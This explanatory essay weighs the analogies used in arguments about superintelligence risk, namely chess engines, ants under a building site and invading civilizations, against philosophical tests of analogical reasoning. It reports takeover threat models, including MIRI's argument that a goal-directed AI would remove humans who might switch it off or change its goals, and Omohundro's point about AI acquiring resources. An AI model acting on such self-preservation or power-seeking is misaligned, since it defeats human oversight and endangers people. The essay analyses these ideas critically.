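# Comparing superhuman AI to chess engines, ants and invading civilizations

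## What the comparisons are and what each is meant to show

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task that matters. Nobody has built one, so people who argue about the dangers often rely on comparisons with familiar things: a chess program that beats every human player, ants under a building site, a few hundred Spanish soldiers landing in Mexico. These comparisons are meant to show different things, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

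The definition above is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word into general use. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes him as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, uses a stronger definition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) applies the word only to AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such an AI would win a war with humanity almost by definition, so the only open question is whether anyone could build it. Bostrom's definition is more useful for weighing the comparisons because it leaves open whether a mind that out-thinks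 everybody would also win.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a story designed to draw out a particular intuition, which may be sound or misleading. All four comparisons below work as intuition pumps, though people often present them as evidence too.

### The four comparisons

The chess engine is the most exact comparison. A person playing Stockfish, the strongest chess program, cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But they can predict with great confidence who will win. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident that it will reach its goal. The comparison is a reply to people who doubt the danger because nobody can say exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. MIRI also uses Stockfish to show that a program can be persistent without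 anything like a human desire. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy, and when a move blocks its plan, it immediately finds another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, popularised a comparison in the form of a diagram. People tend to picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a line that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the two humans are almost at the same point, and there is no obvious reason for the line to stop just beyond Einstein.

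The comparison with ants is meant to show that a superhuman AI could harm people without hating them. Builders who pour concrete over a nest kill the ants without hating them, because the nest is where they want to put a building.

The last comparison is to an invading civilization. The historical version is Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro bringing down the Aztec and Inca empires with small forces, and the imaginary version is an invasion from another planet. In both, the defenders are numerous and on their own ground, but they lose to strangers whose capabilities they do not understand.

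### Three separate claims

These comparisons are used to make three claims. The *gap claim* is that minds far more capable than any human are possible. The *victory claim* is that such a mind would win a conflict with humanity. The *indifference claim* is that such a mind could harm people without hostility, because it does not care about them.

Yudkowsky's line is meant to support the gap claim. Board games also give that claim some support, though only in a narrow field. According to MIRI, AI went in about a year from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The gap claim is about what is possible and doesn't predict when it will happen. Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that the book's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Undark cites that remark against critics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks,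 who likened the fear of superintelligence to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. Brooks's comparison gives a reason to doubt that superintelligence is close, but not that it is possible.

The chess engine and the invading civilization are both meant to support the claim that a superhuman AI would win a conflict with humans. Chess isolates skill, since both sides start with equal pieces and follow the same rules, but it is much simpler than the real world. Invasions happen in the real world, but their outcomes also depend on ships, weapons, disease and much else besides intelligence.

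The ant comparison is meant to support the claim about indifference, and it assumes the other two claims. Listeners take it for granted that the ants can't win, so the story gives someone who doubts that an AI could overpower humanity no reason to change their mind.

Each claim can be true while another is false. Minds far more capable than ours might be possible and still lose to us, because they are few, confined, or dependent on something only people can provide. Stockfish is indifferent to its opponent but threatens nobody, so indifference does not imply that an AI would defeat us. Parents are far more capable than their infants and would win any contest with them, but they are not indifferent to them. Someone may also accept that a superintelligence would win and would not care about us, while believing that no one can build one. A warning of catastrophe needs the gap claim, the victory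 claim, and some reason for the AI to do harm. The indifference claim offers such a reason without requiring the AI to hate anyone.

### From Butler to Hawking

The early texts combine these claims in different ways, which is the best evidence that the claims are separate. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, received a letter signed "Cellarius" from Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had read Darwin and applied the theory of evolution to machinery. In the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He wrote that machines were acquiring a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect had been to humanity, and that in time man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to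 man".

Butler expected machines to surpass people and rule them, but to rule kindly. People look after horses and sheep because they need them, and machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler also saw that this protection might end once machines could reproduce, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. The letter's tone is hard to take entirely seriously, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine on earth.

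H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) combines the comparisons to ants and invaders. It opens with Martians whose minds are to ours as ours are to "those of the beasts that perish", and who study humanity as a man with a microscope studies creatures in a drop of water. Both images illustrate a gap in intelligence. A few paragraphs later, the narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, given what Europeans had done to the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians. The appeal to colonial conquest is therefore at least as old as the modern story of alien invasion. Wells believed that settlers had exterminated the Tasmanians, but Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

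The ants appear late in *The War of the Worlds*, in the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill*. An artilleryman from the beaten army tells the narrator that this "never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants build their cities and fight their own wars until people want them out of the way, and then they go. This is close to the modern form of the indifference claim, but the soldier then adds that humans are "eatable ants". The Martians want people for food, and he expects them to breed humans in cages. Near the end, the narrator hears that a Martian has destroyed the town of Leatherhead without provocation, as a boy might crush an ant hill for the pleasure of power. The ants are in the way in the first comparison, useful as food in the second and a plaything in the third, and only the first fits the indifference claim.

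The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* are more powerful than humans and defeat every army sent against them, but they still lose. They die of Earth's bacteria, to which they have no resistance, and human ingenuity plays no part in their defeat.

Half a century later the claim moved from satire and fiction to the people who were building computers. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, Turing said, and he referred the audience to *Erewhon*,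 the novel in which Butler had used the ideas from the 1863 letter. Turing goes from machines surpassing people to machines taking control in a single sentence, without describing a war or what the machines would want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued for the gap claim without using a comparison. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good had described the idea by 1959, according to Muehlhauser, and published its best-known version in 1965. The argument also weakens Butler's reassurance, since machines that design their successors have one less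 reason to keep people around.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so it was not originally a warning. Good writes that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (as reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). The collection of Good quotations on organism.earth includes the sentence about the last invention but omits this condition. It also includes Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

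By the late 1990s, people who discussed machines smarter than humans often compared humans to ants. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who led a brain-building group in Japan, had argued in 1989 that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms and could never be sure that far superior machines would not view people the same way. He made the point with ants in 1999. The programmer Hal Finney had already used the comparison in July 1998, when he suggested on a mailing list that humans might be like ants to later intelligences and still predict some of what those intelligences did. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Hanson (1998) replied that the "human ant analogy" was disturbing because people have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. He attributed this to people having no way to tell ants what to do in return for a reward, and thought humans were in a better position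 than ants.

The best-known version of the ant comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose answers to questions from Reddit users appeared on 8 October 2015 (Hawking, *Science AMA Series*, 2015; UPI, 2015). A teacher had asked how to talk to students who imagined an evil AI like the one in the *Terminator* films. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied (reprinted in full in Tegmark, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, 2015). He wrote that the teacher was probably no "evil ant-hater", but that anyone running a green hydroelectric scheme would still flood the land where an anthill stood, and "too bad for the ants".

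Two details of Hawking's wording are often missed. He made the danger conditional: a superintelligent AI will be very good at reaching its goals, and people are in trouble *if* those goals are not aligned with theirs. The anthill illustrates what would follow from a mismatch but gives no reason to expect one. Hawking also did not say that the engineer fails to notice the ants. In Undark's retelling, the engineers "don't care or even notice", but the claim about indifference requires only that they don't care. Failing to notice is also a less plausible picture of an AI that people have built and trained.

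Hawking's other answers the same day covered some of what the anthill comparison leaves out. To describe the gap in intelligence, Hawking used snails instead, saying that machines' intelligence might exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. When a biologist doubted that an AI would compete with people at all, Hawking replied with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that survives and has more resources, and that some of those resources now belong to people.

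### Who uses the comparisons now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the interviews that followed brought the comparisons to a wide audience. Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that when people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". The computer scientist Cal Newport took this to mean that people would be too puny for the machines to consider at all. But MIRI argue in their own essay that a goal-directed AI would have reason to consider people carefully, because they might switch it off or change its goals, and that it would treat them as obstacles to remove. Ants pose no such threat to builders, so the skyscraper comparison illustrates harm as a side effect, while MIRI's argument also depends on deliberate harm.

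In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport complained instead that Yudkowsky went straight to the consequences of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would create it. Newport compared this to a bioethics lecture on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, given by someone who had never shown that cloning one was feasible. The charge is fair to the skyscraper story, which takes the gap for granted, but less fair to MIRI, which argues for the gap at length elsewhere. Newport also relied on the state of the technology, writing that the best coding models struggled to produce anything much beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence is out of date, because in late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The objection now has to rest on the distance between such work and superintelligence.

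A safety researcher who shared Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments under his essay that human brains run on some set of algorithms, and that the same algorithms on faster and larger hardware would amount to superintelligence even if no machine ever improved itself. The researcher also answered the dinosaur comparison, saying that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and some founders of the field were warning that it might kill everyone, then people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

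## How to judge an argument from analogy

Newport's cloned dinosaur and the reply to it were both analogies. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say what separates good analogical arguments from bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has found an acceptable rule, but several tests expose weak arguments.

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the *source*, to draw a conclusion about a case people want to learn about, the *target*. The two are similar in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true.

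A useful example to practise on comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets. Reid noted that the planets orbit the sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabited them too. The encyclopedia restates the argument for Mars alone:

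| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

The row about moons is a later addition, since astronomers discovered the moons of Mars only in 1877.

### Similarities and causes

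The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse used tables like this in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. A *horizontal* relation, read across the table, is a similarity or difference between the two cases, such as both planets having moons. A *vertical* relation, read down a column, connects features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. An example would be the Moon helping life to begin on Earth, if it did. Reid's list contains only horizontal relations. These similarities give a reason to expect life on Mars only if something Mars shares with Earth helped life begin here.

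Hesse also sorted the rows of the table into three groups, borrowing two terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) explains the groups with Hesse's comparison of the Earth and the Moon. The *positive analogy* consists of known similarities, such as both being spherical. The *negative analogy* consists of known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Humans would be in this group for someone who knew that the Earth had them but not whether the Moon did.

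The conclusion of an argument from analogy always starts out in the neutral analogy, the properties that the two cases are not yet known to share or to differ in. John Stuart Mill dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the other planets that a few similarities could not count for much. This worry is stronger for superintelligence, because most of what we know about chess engines, ants or any other source of comparison may or may not be true of it.

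Counting shared properties is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no agreed method of counting them and the people who list them are rarely neutral. An advocate will look for similarities and a critic for differences. Mill, by contrast, thought that if two things agreed in nine of ten known properties, there was a 0.9 probability that they would agree in another.

Counting similarities also ignores their relevance. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science Norton quotes Hesse, who wrote that the argument for human beings on Venus was stronger than the argument for human beings on the Moon, because Venus is more similar to the Earth. She added that the argument would be weak or invalid if one of the differences tended to prevent people from living there. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and that difference outweighs all the similarities.

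Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy: some observable similarities, causal relations in the source, and no known difference in anything essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds all three too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. The guess was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, and he ended his note with "Let the experiment be made." The problem with the third requirement is that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. The Moon's lack of air matters a great deal if the conclusion is that people live there, but hardly matters if the conclusion is that it has mountains.

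### Structure and surface

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people understand an analogy by carrying over the relations between things rather than the properties of the things themselves. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and the analogy holds whether or not both are cylinders.

Gentner also proposed the systematicity principle, which holds that people drawing an analogy prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Her main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than the planets. People carry over the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron because mass is connected to attraction and orbits, but they ignore the difference in temperature because it plays no part in the motion.

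Reid's argument does surprisingly well by this standard, because orbits, moons and gravity form a connected system on both planets. But that system explains how planets move and doesn't involve life, so the shared structure would support a conclusion about the motion of a Martian moon but gives almost no support to one about Martian life.

A similarity can even count against the conclusion of an analogy, as noted in the encyclopedia. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is cold now but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica is more like present-day Mars than ancient Mars. Yet the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars, because freezing temperatures hinder life.

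Experimental evidence also suggests that the first comparison to come to mind may not be a good one. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study in which the psychologists Trench and Minervino asked people to think of a persuasive analogy for a situation that had the same underlying structure as part of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when there was little surface resemblance. People mostly recall cases that look similar, even when they remember one with the right structure.

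### Bartha's two tests

The Canadian philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, begins with the vertical relations. He says a good argument from analogy must pass two tests. First, the arguer must state a clear link, in the source, between the shared features and the further feature being inferred for the target. Bartha calls this link the *prior association*, and it can be a cause, a mathematical proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no known critical difference that would prevent this. He calls this the *potential for generalization*.

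A difference between two cases is critical when the argument depends on the feature that one of them lacks. Easwaran explains in a review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* that one known critical difference defeats the argument, while other differences only weaken it. The *decisive feature* of an analogy is the similarity without which the conclusion does not follow.

Reid's argument fails the first test as it stands. He listed features the planets share without explaining how any of them helps support life. Sunlight is the easiest to defend, since most living things on Earth depend on its energy, but it isn't enough, because Mercury has plenty of it too. Life on Earth also needs liquid water and an atmosphere, and Reid listed neither.

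Adding water and air gives the argument a link and gives scientists something to look for. Easwaran describes how discoveries then weakened or strengthened the argument. It became much weaker when scientists learned that Mars lacks the atmosphere and liquid water that life on Earth depends on. It recovered, at least for ancient Mars, when they learned that the planet had both several billion years ago. The cold on Mars seemed like a critical difference until biologists found life inside Antarctic ice and rocks.

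Reid's list counts having a moon as a similarity, but stating how a moon might matter to life reveals what may be a critical difference between Earth and Mars. Some scientists conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools. If they are right, a moon matters because it raises tides, and the moons of Mars are too small to do that.

Passing both tests would show only that the possibility of life on Mars is worth taking seriously. Bartha defends this modest conclusion with the example of a woman buying a used car. If she is still considering one car, and she knows of no difference between it and a second car that matters to her, she should still be considering the second car too. She doesn't have to think the second car will turn out to be better.

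Norton objects that no set of tests will ever be complete, and that the conclusion really rests on facts about the target. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun, as peaks on Earth do at dawn. Norton observes that Galileo could equally have mentioned a person's head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The inference needed only the fact that sunlight casts shadows on the Moon as it does everywhere else, so anyone who knows that fact doesn't need the comparison.

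In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula, but argues that the general fact is often what people are trying to find out, so they can't start from it. That fairly describes Reid's position in 1785 and anyone's position on superintelligence today. Still, if a comparison with chess or conquest relies on a general fact about skill or power, it helps to follow Norton's advice where possible by stating the fact and checking it directly.

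An argument can also satisfy both of Bartha's conditions and still be wrong. Sound and water waves need a medium to travel through, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, which they called the ether. They could state the link between being a wave and needing a medium, and the analogy seemed strong given everything they knew. Physicists gave up the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

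### Four uses of an analogy

How strict the tests should be depends on what the comparison is used for. The least demanding use is to illustrate a claim. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*, quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wanted to borrow clear physical ideas from one science for use in another "without adopting a physical theory". Hawking's anthill can similarly illustrate harm without malice, however much people differ from ants. The differences start to matter when someone offers the anthill as evidence that an AI will behave like the engineer. This shift from illustration to evidence is a large part of what the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to in most analogies for AI risk.

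An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Researchers had previously seen this only with morphine, so he conjectured that the drug might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy gave Schaumann a reason to run the tests that provided the evidence. Nobody can yet run the equivalent test on a superintelligence, so hypotheses about it may remain untested for some time.

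One real case is enough to show that something is possible. The Antarctic microbes show that living things can survive in extreme cold, so cold alone does not rule out life on Mars. An invented case cannot show that something is possible, so Wells's Martians are no evidence that an invasion from another planet could happen. Even a real case may prove less than it seems to. The microbes do not show, for example, that life could begin in extreme cold.

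Showing that an outcome is likely takes much more. It requires either a record of how often the outcome occurs in similar cases or enough understanding of the mechanism to know that the target will behave the same way. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both, but no comparison between superintelligence and anything else is that close.

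The Earth shows why a single case can't provide a probability. We know from it that planets can have life, but not whether one planet in two has life or one in a million. If an astronomer picked a planet at random and found life on it, that discovery would be 500,000 times more likely in the first case than in the second. But nobody picked the Earth at random. The people asking the question were bound to live on a planet with life, however few such planets there are.

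Historical examples have a similar problem when people choose them because of how they ended. The fall of the Aztec empire shows that a small invading force can help bring down a large state. To say how often that happens, a historian would also have to count the small forces that failed.

One case is sometimes enough to generalize from. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect other samples of the same compound to melt at the same temperature, because samples of a pure compound are known to behave alike. We don't know that minds much more capable than our own behave alike.

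Analogies also tend to consist of facts people already know, which limits how far they can change a probability. In the standard account, evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* when P(*H* | *E* and *K*) is greater than P(*H* | *K*), where *K* is everything already known. If *E* is already part of *K*, the two probabilities are equal. People knew that builders bury ants' nests before anyone applied this to AI, so hearing the comparison adds no new evidence. It might still show someone that they had dismissed an idea too quickly. The encyclopedia describes a similar role in science, where an analogy can give a new hypothesis enough initial probability to be worth testing.

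### Questions to ask of each comparison

Anyone who uses one of these comparisons to argue about superintelligence should be able to answer six questions:

1. Is it an argument for the gap claim, the victory claim or the indifference claim, and is its purpose to illustrate the claim, suggest it, show that it is possible or show that it is likely?
2. What is the decisive feature, and how does it lead to the outcome in the source?
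3. Is there reason to think that a superintelligence would have that feature?
4. Is there a known difference that would stop the link from carrying over?
5. Did someone choose the source because of how it turned out, and how often have similar cases turned out differently?
6. Is there more direct evidence about AI on the same point?

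## The case that humans would be outmatched: the chess engine

The chess engine comparison is a reply to people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said he could not predict how a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI would go, for the same reason he could not predict how a listener would lose to the chess engine Stockfish.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine as more than an illustration, because they think it gives a reason to expect that humanity would lose to a superhuman AI. Their argument depends on the engine's skill at choosing actions that lead to a goal.

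### Knowing the winner but not the moves

The idea came from a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that once intelligences greater than ours exist, the world will pass beyond our understanding. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, opens with his account of the episode. Yudkowsky wrote many of Arbital's pages on AI.

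Yudkowsky agrees with Vinge that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but he thinks they may still be able to predict the outcome. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Even the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But they knew it would choose moves in order to win.

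Vinge's principle is about what people can foresee unaided in the time they have. A reader objected on Arbital that anyone could, in theory, predict a chess program's every move by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would be running the program by hand, and no game lasts long enough. Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, its developers report. Someone who checked one position a second, day and night, would need almost sixteen years to check 500 million.

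In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained why the outcome of a chess game is easier to predict than the moves. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He could only guess the best move in each position, so he would guess the same move for either man. He could still test his belief that Kasparov was the better player, because it implied that Kasparov would probably win.

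Vingean uncertainty grows with the other player's skill, so a better chess program's next move is harder to predict, even though you can be more sure that it will beat you. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument with Stockfish 17 on the website of their 2025 book, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They also extend it to AI that acts in the real world.

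### RandomBlue

You can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In every position, you assign a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to do far better against RandomBlue.

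A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a player has three possible moves. Each move independently gives a winning chance of either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability, and you can't tell which. An expert can tell, and picks one of the best moves. You have no reason to favour any of the three, so you give each a probability of one third. RandomBlue uses those probabilities and has an average winning chance of 0.4. The expert does badly only if all three moves are poor, which happens one time in eight:

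(7/8 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.55

You made the same forecast for both players, but the expert's winning chance is 0.15 higher. You know the expert's choice will depend on facts you can't see, but you can't express that in a forecast of single moves.

The difference grows with the number of moves, even though the expert's choice becomes harder to guess:

| Possible moves | Your chance of guessing the expert's move | RandomBlue's winning chance | Expert's winning chance |
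|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

You also learn more from a surprising move by the expert than from one by RandomBlue. Suppose there are only two moves, and you know the obvious one has a winning chance of 0.4. The other looks like a blunder, but you think there is a 10% chance that it is worth 0.6 and a 90% chance that it is worth 0.2. The expert will play it only if it is worth 0.6, so you expect both the expert and RandomBlue to play it one time in ten. If the expert plays it, you learn that the expert's winning chance is 0.6, but you learn nothing about the move if RandomBlue plays it, so your estimate of RandomBlue's winning chance is only 0.24.

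A strange move from an expert can be bad news for the opponent, but Arbital notes that it may also mean the move you expected was worse than you thought.

RandomBlue has a forerunner in Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), where a random player chose moves using Yudkowsky's guesses about what Kasparov would play. One reader suggested letting Kasparov supply the probabilities instead. That random player would be very strong, and it would be perfect if Kasparov could solve chess. The gap in strength between a player and its random copy therefore depends on how much the forecaster doesn't know.

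Another reader of the essay pointed out that someone who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and that their surprising moves make you more confident of beating them. Being unable to predict an AI is therefore no evidence that it would win. To be confident that a player will win, you have to know that they are trying to win and are good at it, and in chess you learn this from their results.

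### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure results with Elo ratings, which are numbers for playing strength. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If *D* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, gives this formula in *Some comments on the Rating system* as a close approximation to its official tables. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, which is an expected score of about 0.91, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

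Stockfish is rated about 3700, and the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses these figures to put the odds at about 100 to 1. The 818-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.991 per game, so Carlsen could expect roughly one point from 112 games, probably from two draws, because draws are so common at the top level. Carlsen at his peak would have had the same lead over a strong club player rated 2064. The table in FIDE (2023) gives the stronger player an expected score of 1.0 for any difference above 735 points.

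These figures are approximate. Carlsen earned his rating against people, while Stockfish's comes from games against other programs, and no formula converts one scale into the other. Stockfish's rating also varies between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in one chess variant with shuffled pieces and 4093 in another. At the higher rating, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in a thousand games. The formula for expected scores may also be inaccurate here. The Polish grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja argues that it underestimates the weaker player when the rating difference is very large, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*.

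The engine would still win. Stockfish's developers write that it is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. They released Stockfish 19 in September 2026, and it gained up to 44 points over the previous version.

### Winning without playing perfectly

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a stronger conclusion from large gaps in skill. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on their book's website, they say that when Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should assume that it is good and look for the reason. They call Carlsen *efficient* relative to such a player, meaning that the player can't predict any of the ways in which Carlsen will go wrong. Someone only moderately better than you will usually beat you but isn't efficient in this sense, because some of their moves that look like blunders to you really are blunders.

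Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to people who think they could outwit a superintelligence with a plan that even a human enemy would see coming. If people can spot a weakness in an AI's strategy, an AI that is efficient relative to them can spot it too.

This conclusion holds only if the AI is much more skilled than it would need to be to win. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, nobody knows of an agent that chooses actions this well outside very limited domains. Even a chess engine is efficient only relative to ordinary players, since a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move. Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can assess correctly, but it still beats everyone. An AI could likewise make obvious mistakes and still win. People could benefit from its mistakes only if they could cause them or were at least ready when they happened.

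### What the inference needs

The prediction that Stockfish will beat you relies on a known goal, proven skill at chess, fixed rules and an even start. A conflict between humanity and an AI might have none of these.

An AI's skill makes our defeat likely only if its goals conflict with ours. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, as long as the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the way. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted to help people would probably succeed.

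Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but Arbital argues that we can sometimes be more confident about an agent's methods than about its goals. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Hawking used Omohundro's similar argument that an AI would want resources whatever its final goal was. That may be right, but chess engines don't support it, since Stockfish is far better than any human at chess and has never tried to get more computers.

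The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a similar way. One premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Another is that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect. A third, which the article says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend, is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The chess comparison supports only the first premise.

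The skill also has to be in the right domain. In 1985, Kasparov played thirty-two chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). The machines could already calculate much faster than he could, so a bet on them for that reason would have lost. Even in 1997, Deep Blue beat him by only 3½ to 2½. The winner became predictable later, when programs had a long record of beating the best players. The evidence about engines is now extensive. By May 2026, one list of fast games kept by CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, contained almost two million games.

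There is no such record for conflicts between AI and humanity. MIRI's definition of superintelligence includes superhuman military ability. Under definitions that don't include it, someone still has to show that superhuman thinking would bring superhuman skill in a conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares's broadest example of superhuman judgement is the stock market, which combines the knowledge of so many traders that hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's prices better than the market does. But a market only sets prices. Arbital points out that nobody has found a way to make one design a nuclear power plant, for example. Companies do choose strategies, but they often persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see.

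Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, published the objection that the real world is nothing like chess. Chess is bounded, symmetric and easy to simulate, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. A reader replied that these features explain why superhuman chess programs came first, but are no reason to think that superhuman AI for messier problems is impossible. The reply is a fair defence of the gap claim. It supports the victory claim less, because an AI cannot practise a war against humanity millions of times, except in a simulation that may be wrong.

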